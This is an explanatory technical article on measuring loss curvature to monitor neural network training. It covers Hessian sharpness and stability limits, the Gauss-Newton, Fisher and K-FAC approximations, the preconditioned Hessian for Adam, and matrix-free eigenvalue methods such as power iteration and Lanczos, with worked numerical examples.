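# Measuring loss curvature to monitor neural network training: quantities, software and limits

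## What is loss curvature, and why measure it during training?

Loss curvature is the rate at which the slope of a neural network's training loss changes as the network's weights move in a given direction. Where curvature is low, the slope stays nearly constant over a long distance, so training can take large steps. But where it is high, the slope reverses within a short distance, so a step of the same size overshoots and can increase the loss. Engineers usually monitor the loss and the size of its gradient during a run. Curvature is much harder to measure, but it helps show whether the current step size is too large.

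The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand of them, and the largest language models have more than a trillion. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the training data, averaged over examples. Its gradient is the vector of first derivatives, one per weight, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, multiplies the gradient by a small positive number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weights. Going through all the data for every step would take too long, so practitioners estimate the loss and gradient on a mini-batch, a random sample of examples. Curvature measured on one mini-batch is likewise a noisy estimate of the curvature of the full loss.

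### The Hessian

The gradient alone gives a straight-line forecast of the loss. A second-order Taylor expansion adds the bending. For a small move d away from the weights θ,

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd,

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves.

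The n × n Hessian is symmetric, so it has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. It multiplies each eigenvector by a number, the eigenvalue, which measures how much the loss curves in that direction. Moving a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds ½λt² to the linear approximation of the loss. If λ is positive, the loss curves upward like the inside of a bowl. If λ is negative, it curves downward like the top of a ridge, and if λ is zero, it is straight to second order.

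A loss with only two weights, x and y, is enough to show most of this:

L = ½(100x² + y²).

The gradient is (100x, y). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so its eigenvectors lie along the x and y axes, with eigenvalues 100 and 1 respectively. The surface is a long, narrow valley with steep walls and a floor along the y axis. In a real network, an eigenvector typically combines many weights, and the Hessian changes from point to point.

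Because of that change, the expansion holds only near the point where it is taken. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how far it holds for a language model with 150 million weights. They saved a copy of the model after every 10% of the run, then continued training from each copy on a quadratic approximation of the loss. The approximation used only the part of the Hessian that remains when the network's outputs are treated as linear in the weights. At a batch size of 64, approximations from the first half of training predicted the true fall in loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the run, while those from near the end did so for more than 8%. A curvature measurement can therefore predict the loss further ahead late in training than early on.

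### The largest stable learning rate

On the two-weight valley, one step of gradient descent replaces x with x − 100ηx = (1 − 100η)x and y with (1 − η)y, so each weight is multiplied by its own fixed factor. The x coordinate shrinks only if its factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η below 2/100 = 0.02. At η = 0.019 the factor is −0.9, so x crosses the valley floor on every step but lands 10% closer to it each time. At η = 0.021 the factor is −1.1, so x lands 10% further away each time and diverges. The y coordinate converges at any learning rate below 2.

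The general case works the same way. On a quadratic loss with its minimum at θ*, the gradient is H(θ − θ*), so a step multiplies the remaining error θ − θ* by the matrix I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. Written in the eigenvector directions, this is one separate multiplication for each eigenvalue, by 1 − ηλ. All the errors shrink only if every one of these factors lies strictly between −1 and 1. When all the eigenvalues are positive, the largest sets the limit:

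η < 2 / sharpness,

where sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Turned round, a given learning rate tolerates sharpness up to 2/η. If any eigenvalue is negative, its factor exceeds 1 at every learning rate and the weights move away along that direction, which is how gradient descent leaves a saddle point.

The threshold also determines which minima gradient descent can settle in. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example with one weight and two minima, a deep one with curvature 1.81 and a shallower one with curvature 0.98. From the same starting point, gradient descent converges to the deep minimum at η = 0.5 but ends in the shallow one at η = 2. At η = 2 the curvature threshold is 1, so iterates near the deep minimum move away from it.

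The limit 2/η applies to plain gradient descent on the full data set, and other optimisers have different limits. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, proved that the limit is (2 + 2β)/η with Polyak momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. At the common setting β = 0.9, this is 3.8/η. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, cover such cases with one formula, which multiplies 2/η by factors that account for the optimiser's memory of past gradients. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which give each weight its own step size, also require a rescaled Hessian.

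On a true quadratic, gradient descent diverges when sharpness exceeds 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found that neural networks trained with full-batch gradient descent typically reach this threshold and keep training there, with a loss that fluctuates from step to step but falls over the longer run. Sharpness above 2/η therefore means that gradient descent is unstable on the local quadratic approximation, but the run may still succeed.

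### What the loss and the gradient norm miss

The valley shows how an instability can grow out of sight. Start gradient descent at x = 0.001, y = 1 with η = 0.021. The sharpness is 100 everywhere and the limit is 2/0.021, or about 95, so a measurement before the first step would already reveal the problem. The familiar readings take longer to turn:

| Step | x | y | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
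| 0 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 13 | −0.003 | 0.759 | 0.289 | 0.83 |
| 33 | −0.023 | 0.496 | 0.150 | 2.37 |
| 48 | 0.097 | 0.361 | 0.536 | 9.71 |

The gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector, falls for 13 steps and then rises. The loss falls for 33 steps because progress along y lowers it by more than the growing swings in x raise it. By step 48, the loss is higher than at the start.

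The gradient norm also doesn't determine how a step will change the loss. At the point (0.01, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (0, 1) it is (0, 1), so both have norm 1. With η = 0.1, one step from the first point moves x to −0.09 and raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.405, while one step from the second moves y to 0.9 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. The outcomes differ because the curvature along the gradient, gᵀHg divided by gᵀg, is 100 at the first point and 1 at the second. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, write this quantity as a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, in which each eigenvalue's weight depends on how much of the gradient lies along its eigenvector. It cannot exceed the sharpness, and it equals the sharpness when the gradient lies along the direction of highest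 curvature.

*Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021), which introduced a debugging tool of that name, makes the plainest case for monitoring such quantities during real training runs. It describes engineers who train deep networks as "flying blind", since a loss curve shows that a run is going badly without showing why. The paper illustrates this with two runs whose loss curves are virtually the same. In one, the learning rate is too high and the weights jump back and forth between the walls of a valley. In the other, the learning rate is too low and the weights move in tiny steps. The two runs need opposite fixes, and an engineer could not choose between them from the loss alone. The gradient norm can distinguish a run that is slow because of its learning rate from one stuck on a plateau. Schneider and colleagues turn to the Hessian for cases where first-derivative measurements like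 this fail.

Recent experience with large models supports the complaint. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training a language model with 375 billion weights while an automatic monitor tracked only the training loss. The engineers counted 267 loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the loss, in the first of two training phases, including those on stretches of training that they later discarded. Over both phases they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model 40 times. They then tested whether the gradient norm could have predicted the spikes. The odds of a spike were nearly twice as high when the norm had been unusually high in the previous ten steps, but they suspect that this rise was already part of the spike. Elevated norms 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably help predict spikes.

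Training can also be unstable with almost no change in the loss. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) perturbed a language model's weights by only 10⁻⁵ at a checkpoint they had identified as sensitive. After 200 more training steps, the perturbed model's most likely next word differed from the original's in 35.7% of cases, but the loss on held-out data had hardly changed. They found the checkpoint with their own sensitivity score, which takes the optimiser's internal state into account and is not a Hessian eigenvalue. Both studies show that the usual measurements can miss instability, but neither establishes whether measuring curvature would reveal it.

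### Three ways to summarise the Hessian

A network has as many eigenvalues as weights, so any monitor has to compress them. Three summaries are in common use.

The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which sets the stability limit, and it leaves out the other eigenvalues. It is 100 both in the valley and in the round bowl L = ½(100x² + 100y²). Gradient descent with η = 0.01 reaches the bottom of the bowl in one step, but in the valley even the best fixed learning rate needs about 230 steps to reduce both weights' distances from the minimum to 1% of their starting values. The difference comes from the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which can't be calculated from sharpness alone. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) found the same effect in real networks. They built two networks that differed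 only in how a normalisation layer computed its statistics. The largest eigenvalues were almost exactly equal, but the networks trained at vastly different speeds.

The trace is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. It also equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which makes it easier to estimate, and dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature. The trace doesn't show how curvature is distributed across directions. The valley's trace is 101, but so is that of a loss with 101 weights and a curvature of only 1 in every direction. A worse problem is that negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones, so the saddle L = ½(100x² − 100y²) has trace zero, the same as a flat plain. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) avoids the trace for this reason and uses the root mean square of the diagonal entries, which is 100 for the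 saddle.

The third summary, the spectral density, keeps the most information. It is the distribution of all the eigenvalues, smoothed into a curve that shows what share of them lies near each value. For the valley, the curve has two equal peaks, at 1 and at 100. For trained networks, it usually shows most eigenvalues close to zero and a few much larger ones. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) recommend it in *PyHessian* because the top eigenvalues may be a poor guide to how the loss behaves overall in a network with millions of weights. The spectral density leaves out the eigenvectors, so it cannot show which weights or layers the steep directions involve. A single extreme eigenvalue among ten million also makes up only a ten-millionth of the total, so it would not be visible on a plot with an ordinary scale.

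All three summaries would be easy to compute from the full Hessian, but for a model with n weights, that matrix has n² entries. For n = 7 billion, an ordinary size for a language model that fits on one machine, that is 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At four bytes each, they would take 196 exabytes, or 98 if only one of the two symmetric halves were stored, compared with 28 gigabytes for the weights. Even a network with one million weights would need four terabytes for its full Hessian, and computing the eigenvalues exactly would then take time proportional to n³. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) list flagging instabilities, collapse and shifts in the data among the uses of curvature measurements, and note that developers of large models rarely have these measurements.

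## Which curvature matrix is being measured?

Software that reports a network's curvature may be measuring any of several matrices. The Hessian is the most direct choice, but many tools use the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Fisher matrix or the empirical Fisher instead, because they take less computation or have no negative eigenvalues. The documentation of *hessian-eigenthings*, a library that offers the Hessian, Gauss-Newton and empirical Fisher separately, warns that they are easy to confuse. They can give very different readings on the same network at the same moment.

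### Splitting the Hessian in two

The loss combines two functions. The network turns its weights and an input into a vector of outputs f, and an output loss ℓ scores f against the correct label y. For one example, the chain rule gives the gradient as

∇L = Jᵀe,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and e is the derivative of ℓ with respect to the outputs. Under the square loss ½‖f − y‖², e is f − y, the error in each output. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. There, e is the vector of predicted probabilities p minus a vector with 1 at the correct answer and 0 elsewhere.

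Both J and e change as the weights move, so differentiating again produces two terms:

H = JᵀQJ + Σⱼ eⱼ∇²fⱼ.

Here Q is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs, and ∇²fⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of output j with respect to the weights. For a data set, both terms are averages over examples.

The Hessian's first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, which equals the whole Hessian if the outputs are linear in the weights. The second, the residual term, weights the second derivatives of each output by the error in that output.

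If ℓ is convex, as the square loss and cross-entropy are, Q has no negative eigenvalues, so neither does G. Any negative curvature in the Hessian must come from the residual term. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) proved a bound on the gap between H and G in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. The bound shrinks with the output errors and reaches zero when the network fits every example perfectly.

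Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, speculates about why G might be the more useful matrix even when the two differ. In G, negative curvature from one example cannot cancel positive curvature from another, so a small sample should give a steadier estimate. He also argues that curvature from the network itself is less reliable over long distances, because its sign may change often.

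### The Fisher and the empirical Fisher

The Fisher matrix measures how quickly a network's predictions change as its weights move. It requires outputs that define a probability distribution over labels. With cross-entropy, the network gives each answer a probability. With the square loss, the distribution is a bell curve of variance 1 centred on the output. In both cases the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct label, up to a constant. If the weights move by a small step d, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is about ½dᵀFd, where

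F = (1/N) Σₙ 𝔼[gₙ(y) gₙ(y)ᵀ], with y drawn from the network's own prediction for example n.

Here gₙ(y) is the gradient of the log-likelihood of label y on example n, and N is the number of examples. The labels in the data do not appear in this formula. Averaging over every possible label is expensive when there are many outputs, so the Monte Carlo Fisher draws M labels ŷ per example from the network's predictions:

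F_MC = (1/NM) Σₙ Σₘ gₙ(ŷₙₘ) gₙ(ŷₙₘ)ᵀ.

According to Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, practitioners usually set M to 1. The empirical Fisher uses the label in the data instead:

F_emp = (1/N) Σₙ gₙ(yₙ) gₙ(yₙ)ᵀ.

The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal for the two most common losses. Since gₙ(y) equals −Jᵀe, the Fisher is the average of Jᵀ𝔼[eeᵀ]J, which is the Gauss-Newton formula with 𝔼[eeᵀ] in place of Q. For the square loss, the sampled errors are independent with variance 1, so 𝔼[eeᵀ] is the identity matrix, and so is Q. For cross-entropy, 𝔼[eeᵀ] and Q both equal diag(p) − ppᵀ.

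For example, with cross-entropy loss, suppose a network gives two possible answers probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Then Q is 0.09M, where M is the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the sampled label is the first answer, eeᵀ is 0.01M, and if it is the second, eeᵀ is 0.81M. The first answer is sampled 90% of the time, so the average of eeᵀ is (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81)M = 0.09M, which equals Q.

The empirical Fisher's factor is 0.01 when the label is the first answer and 0.81 when it is the second. Over many such examples it averages 0.09, the Fisher's value, only if the second answer is correct in 10% of them. The two matrices therefore match when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies and there is enough data. A network that has memorised its training set doesn't meet this condition. If the first answer is always correct, the empirical Fisher's factor is always 0.01, which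 is nine times too small. At 99.9% confidence it is about a thousand times too small.

High accuracy does not guarantee that the empirical Fisher matches the true Fisher either. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression to artificial data. The empirical Fisher was a good approximation at the minimum when the model's assumptions held, where the model's accuracy was 73%. It was a poor one in cases that broke those assumptions, even though accuracy was at least 85%. On a regression task with real data, dividing the gradient by the empirical Fisher gave steps that pointed almost opposite to those from the true Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the empirical Fisher is better seen as measuring gradient noise, because it equals the covariance of the per-example gradients plus the outer product of the average gradient with itself.

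Papers use the names of these matrices inconsistently. Kunstner and colleagues point out that authors closer to statistics often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that machine learning papers call the Fisher. Some machine learning papers call the empirical Fisher just "the Fisher". *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) labels the formula for the empirical Fisher as both "empirical Fisher" and "generalized Gauss-Newton".

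The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices can also differ. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (Botev, Ritter and Barber, 2017) gives the condition for equality, which is that Q must have the same average under the data's labels as under the network's own predictions. This holds whenever Q does not depend on the label. Martens gives an example where Q does depend on the label, a network that outputs both a mean and the logarithm of a variance. The loss is then no longer convex in the outputs, so the Gauss-Newton matrix can have negative eigenvalues, but the Fisher still cannot.

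### One weight, three answers

A network with one weight w, output w² and target 1 has the loss

L = ½(w² − 1)².

The output has first derivative 2w and second derivative 2, and its error is w² − 1. The Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore (2w)² = 4w², and the residual term is 2(w² − 1). Together they give the Hessian, 6w² − 2. The empirical Fisher is the squared gradient, 4w²(w² − 1)². Each "matrix" here is a single number:

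| w | Hessian | Gauss-Newton and Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 11.5 | 9 | 14.0625 |

At w = 0.5 the loss curves downward, so the Hessian is negative, but the Gauss-Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher are both positive. At w = 1, the minimum, the empirical Fisher is zero because the gradient is zero. An engineer who read it as curvature would conclude that any learning rate was safe, but the curvature there is 4, so gradient descent is stable only for learning rates below 0.5. At w = 1.5 the Hessian exceeds the Gauss-Newton matrix, so Gauss-Newton is not an upper limit on curvature.

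The Monte Carlo Fisher at w = 1 is 4ε², where ε is the random difference between the sampled label and the output. Its average is 4, but a draw of ε = 0.5 gives 1 and ε = 2 gives 16. With one sampled label per example, the estimate is steady only when averaged over many examples.

The Hessian and Gauss-Newton matrices can also differ in ordinary networks, which do not square a weight as this example does. Martens remarks that the two matrices coincide wherever the Hessian exists if the network uses piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. That is true only of the entries for pairs of weights in the same layer. Suppose two layers have one positive weight each, a and b, and the input is 1. The output is ab, and with target 1 the loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0.5, the Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, while the Hessian has 0.75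 and −0.25. The difference comes from the mixed second derivative of ab, which links the two layers.

### K-FAC and its eigenvalue correction

The Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices are as large as the Hessian, so storing them needs a further approximation. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, a two-step approximation of the Fisher.

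The first step drops all interactions between layers and keeps one block of the matrix per layer. In the two-layer example at a = b = 1, every entry of the Gauss-Newton matrix is 1 and its largest eigenvalue is 2. Without the entries that link the layers, the largest eigenvalue is 1, half the true value.

The second step compresses each block. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs h by a weight matrix, and let δ be the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight that connects input i to output j is hᵢδⱼ. The block's entry for this weight and the one that connects input k to output l is therefore the average of hᵢδⱼhₖδₗ over examples. K-FAC approximates this entry by multiplying the average of hᵢhₖ by the average of δⱼδₗ. The averages of hᵢhₖ form a matrix A, and the averages of δⱼδₗ form a matrix B. The approximate block is their Kronecker product A ⊗ B, which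 multiplies each entry of A by the whole of B.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has 10¹² entries. A and B have a million entries each, so together they take up 8 megabytes instead of 4 terabytes. Inverting the block also takes much less computation, since it only requires inverting A and B.

The approximation is exact if the input products and gradient products are uncorrelated across examples. Otherwise it can be too high or too low. For example, with one weight and two examples, if h² is 1 and 9 while δ² is 9 and 1, the true average of h²δ² is 9, but K-FAC gives 5 × 5 = 25. If δ² is instead 1 and 9, the true average is 41 and K-FAC still gives 25.

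George and colleagues corrected this with EKFAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC). It keeps the eigenvectors of A and B, which together define perpendicular directions for the layer's weights, and measures the average squared gradient along each direction. This takes one extra number per weight, so the example layer needs 3 million numbers instead of 2 million. They proved that EKFAC is at least as close to the true block as K-FAC in Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. In the one-weight layer it gives exactly 9 and 41. Each average is the block's curvature along one direction, so the largest can never exceed the block's largest eigenvalue. K-FAC can overestimate the curvature along a direction, as it did by giving 25 instead of 9.

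The name K-FAC can also refer to approximations of different matrices. Dangel and colleagues explain in their tutorial that the gradients used to build B determine whether K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Monte Carlo Fisher or the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues note that other developers have re-implemented K-FAC with the empirical Fisher. The choice of matrix matters for uses beyond optimisation, such as finding text that a language model has memorised.

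Keeping only the diagonal of a curvature matrix takes even less storage, at one number per weight. Granziol, Wan and Garipov (2019) show in *Deep Curvature Suite* that such approximations can be arbitrarily bad. For example, if every entry of the matrix is 1, the diagonal entries are 1 however large the matrix is, but the largest eigenvalue equals the number of weights.

### The preconditioned Hessian

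Adaptive optimisers need another change. Adam keeps a running average ν of each weight's squared gradients and divides that weight's step by √ν plus a small constant. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, the preconditioned Hessian is

P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2).

If an optimizer divides each weight's gradient by a fixed number, multiplying each weight by the square root of its number turns the method into ordinary gradient descent. The preconditioned Hessian is the Hessian in these rescaled coordinates, and its largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness.

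Adam's rescaling can change which direction has the highest curvature. The loss L = ½(100x² + y²) has curvature 100 along x and 1 along y. If past gradients lead Adam to divide its x updates by 10 and its y updates by 0.01, the rescaled curvatures are 10 and 100. Adam is then closer to instability along y, the flatter direction of the original loss.

*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) gives the stability limit on the preconditioned sharpness for Adam with its divisors frozen as (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), where β₁ controls how long the optimiser remembers past gradients. At the usual β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η, ten times the 3.8/η for Polyak momentum, because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁ = 0.1. In the paper's full-batch experiments with real Adam, whose divisors keep changing, the preconditioned sharpness levelled off around this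 limit while the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising. An engineer who watched only the ordinary sharpness could mistake this normal rise for growing instability. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) analyses Adam's exact step-by-step dynamics and identifies "active curvature" as the relevant quantity for stability, so the preconditioned sharpness may not remain the preferred measurement for Adam.

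### What each matrix costs

Most of these measurements multiply the matrix by one vector at a time instead of building it, so memory grows in proportion to the number of weights. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite tests in which a product with the Hessian took two to four times as long as a gradient and used two to three times the memory. They also cite an earlier finding that Gauss-Newton products need about half the memory of Hessian products and run nearly twice as fast. Botev and colleagues put the time for a Gauss-Newton product at about two backward passes, which compute the gradients during training.

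| Matrix | Can it be negative? | Cost | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | Yes | Two to four gradients per product | Is gradient descent stable at this learning rate, and is the loss near a saddle? |
| Gauss-Newton | No, if the output loss is convex | About two backward passes per product | How does the loss bend if the outputs are treated as linear in the weights? |
| Fisher | No | Same as Gauss-Newton for common losses; one backward pass per sampled label for the Monte Carlo version | How fast do the predictions change as the weights move? |
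| Empirical Fisher | No | Little beyond the training gradient | How much do gradients vary between examples? |
| K-FAC and EKFAC | No | 2 or 3 million stored numbers for a 1,000 × 1,000 layer | Which directions within a layer have high curvature? |
| Preconditioned Hessian | Yes | Same as the Hessian, plus a rescaling with numbers that the optimiser already stores | Is Adam stable at this learning rate? |

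## How can eigenvalues be computed without storing the matrix?

Most methods for measuring curvature treat the matrix as a function that takes a vector and returns the matrix times that vector. A few dozen of these products are often enough to find the largest eigenvalue or estimate the trace.

One small loss can illustrate all of these methods:

L = x² + xy + y².

If a loss has a Hessian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), multiplying the Hessian by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). The eigenvalues are therefore 3 and 1, and the trace is 4.

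### Hessian-vector products

The Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Software can compute it in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient g.
2. Take the dot product gᵀv, which is a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the weights, treating v as a constant.

Entry i of the result is the sum over j of vⱼ times the derivative of gⱼ with respect to weight i. That derivative is the Hessian's entry in row i and column j, so the result is exactly Hv. In the example, g is (2x + y, x + 2y). For v = (1, 0), the dot product of g and v is 2x + y. Its derivatives are (2, 1), which is the first column of the Hessian.

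Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed that such a product takes about as much computation as a gradient. He differentiated each equation of backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, so that the program computes every intermediate number together with its rate of change along v. Pearlmutter notes that Werbos had derived the same algorithm differently in 1988, by backpropagating through gᵀv as in the three steps above.

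Today's software offers both routes because it can differentiate in two modes. Reverse mode, which includes backpropagation, runs a computation, stores the intermediate values, and works backwards from a single output number to get its derivatives with respect to every weight. Forward mode tracks how each value changes in one chosen direction as the computation runs, so it doesn't need to store values for later.

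The three steps above are reverse-over-reverse, in which a second backward pass goes through the first and needs its stored values. Pearlmutter's method is forward-over-reverse. It runs the gradient computation once while tracking how its values change along v, so it returns the gradient and the Hessian-vector product together. Reverse-over-forward computes gᵀv in forward mode and then backpropagates through it. In theory, all three take about as much computation as four evaluations of the loss, or two gradients.

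Dagréou and colleagues (2024) timed all three methods in a benchmark for ICLR Blogposts, using the image network ResNet-34 and two transformers, one for images and one for text. In JAX, with compiled code, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient, and reverse-over-reverse was slightly slower than the other two methods. In PyTorch, products for the two transformers took four to five times as long as a gradient, and forward-over-reverse was slower than reverse-over-reverse. Dagréou and colleagues suspected that PyTorch's tools for this were immature, since they could not compile the code. The range of two to four gradients given earlier comes from their summary and is below their slowest results, but it is still well above the single backpropagation that Yao and colleagues assumed.

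A program that needs several matrix-vector products at the same weights and on the same data can compute the gradient once, keep the stored values and repeat only the last step. Judging by the JAX timings, each additional product then takes one to two times as long as computing a gradient.

The simplest alternative needs only gradient code. It moves the weights a small distance r along v, recomputes the gradient, subtracts the original gradient and divides by r. The result is approximate because the curvature can change over that distance if r is too large, and rounding error dominates the difference if r is too small.

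Every method below multiplies by the matrix repeatedly and assumes the matrix stays the same. Dangel and colleagues point out that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, breaks this assumption, as do random changes to the training examples. An engineer has to turn both off and use the same data for every product. To measure the curvature of the loss on the full data set, the program computes the product on each batch and averages the results, weighting each batch by its number of examples.

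### Gauss-Newton products

A program can multiply a vector by the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀQJ without building the Jacobian J. It multiplies the vector by J, then by Q and then by Jᵀ.

Suppose a network has weights x and y, outputs x, y and x + y, and a target of 0 for each output. Its square loss, ½(x² + y² + (x + y)²), equals the example loss L. For v = (1, 0), forward mode gives Jv = (1, 0, 1), the rate of change of each output with respect to x. Q is the identity matrix for the square loss, so multiplying by it leaves Jv unchanged. Reverse mode then multiplies by Jᵀ and gives (2, 1). This equals the Hessian-vector product because the outputs are linear in the weights.

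For cross-entropy, Q is diag(p) − ppᵀ, so Qu can be computed by multiplying each entry of u by its probability in p and then subtracting (pᵀu)p. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Q has 10 billion entries for every predicted token, but computing the product requires only p and u, which have 100,000 entries each.

Dangel and colleagues use the same method for the Monte Carlo Fisher and the empirical Fisher, but replace Q with eeᵀ. They compute eeᵀ from sampled labels for the Monte Carlo Fisher and from the real labels for the empirical Fisher. Their method avoids storing a separate gradient for every example, which the more obvious method would require.

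### Power iteration

Power iteration finds one eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by H. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, computes Hv and records vᵀHv as its estimate of the eigenvalue. It then rescales Hv to length 1 and uses the result as the next v. Each multiplication scales the component of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude gradually dominates.

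Starting from (1, 0), the example Hessian gives:

| Products | Direction of v | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (5, 4) | 2.98 | 0.024 |
| 4 | (14, 13) | 2.997 | 0.003 |

The error shrinks about ninefold per product, which is the square of the ratio between the two eigenvalues. If the two largest eigenvalues were 100 and 99, it would shrink by only 2% per product, and each further decimal digit of accuracy would take about 115 products. This slow convergence affects the eigenvector more than the sharpness, because once the components along the other eigenvectors are negligible, any mixture of the top two directions gives an estimate between 99 and 100.

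To find the next eigenvalue, the program runs power iteration again and removes the part of v along the first eigenvector at every step. In the example this leaves only the direction (1, −1), where the estimate is 1.

Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude, which may be negative. On a Hessian H with eigenvalues 3 and −5, it returns −5, although the sharpness is 3. This error is most likely very early in training. Ghorbani and colleagues found that large negative eigenvalues dominated the Hessian at initialisation and disappeared within the first 1% of training steps. The usual remedy is to run power iteration again on H + 5I, whose eigenvalues are 8 and 0, and subtract 5 from the result.

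Power iteration can fail to converge when the largest positive and negative eigenvalues have the same magnitude. The loss 3xy has a Hessian with rows (0, 3) and (3, 0) and eigenvalues 3 and −3. Starting from (1, 0), power iteration alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalue estimate is 0 every time. A monitor that stops once the estimate settles would report zero curvature after two Hessian-vector products.

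Power iteration also fails if the starting vector has no component along the top eigenvector. For the example Hessian, starting from (1, −1) keeps the estimate at 1. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, note that every fixed starting vector fails this way on some matrix, so the start should be random. They add that no known deterministic algorithm is nearly as fast as power iteration with a random start.

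### The Lanczos algorithm

Power iteration discards each vector once it has the next one. The Lanczos algorithm combines the information from all of them:

1. Start with a random vector of length 1.
2. Multiply the latest vector by H, and record α, the dot product of the result with that vector.
3. Subtract from the result its components along the latest vector and the one before it. Record the length β of what remains, rescale it to length 1 and use it as the next vector.
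4. After m products, build an m × m matrix T with the α values on its diagonal and the β values on either side, and compute T's eigenvalues exactly.

The eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values, approximate some of the eigenvalues of H. Since m is usually below a hundred, computing the Ritz values from T takes almost no time.

With (1, 0) as the starting vector, the first product is (2, 1), so α is 2. Subtracting 2 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), so β is 1. The second product is (1, 2), and α is again 2. T has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its eigenvalues are 1 and 3. Lanczos gives both eigenvalues exactly after two products, while power iteration's estimate of the larger one is still 2.8. On the loss 3xy, where power iteration stays at 0, two Lanczos steps give 3 and −3.

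The largest Ritz value is the maximum of vᵀHv over all unit vectors v that are linear combinations of the vectors Lanczos has computed so far. Power iteration's current vector is one such combination, so Lanczos gives an estimate at least as high from the same start and the same number of products. Apart from rounding error, neither method can overestimate the sharpness of the matrix it multiplies by. If the top eigenvalues are 100 and 99 and the rest lie between 0 and 99, the standard convergence bound for Lanczos gives about six products per decimal digit of accuracy, compared with 115 for power iteration.

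Granziol and colleagues correct two common misunderstandings about the Lanczos algorithm. First, it approximates both ends of the spectrum before the middle, so m steps do not return the m largest eigenvalues. In their test on a random 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, the 30 Ritz values covered the whole range of eigenvalues, including the most negative, and did not come close to matching the top 30. Second, running Lanczos on −H + μI, for some number μ, from the same starting vector only flips and shifts the same Ritz values, so it does not reveal eigenvalues that the first run missed. Shifting the matrix does help power iteration, which finds only one eigenvalue per run.

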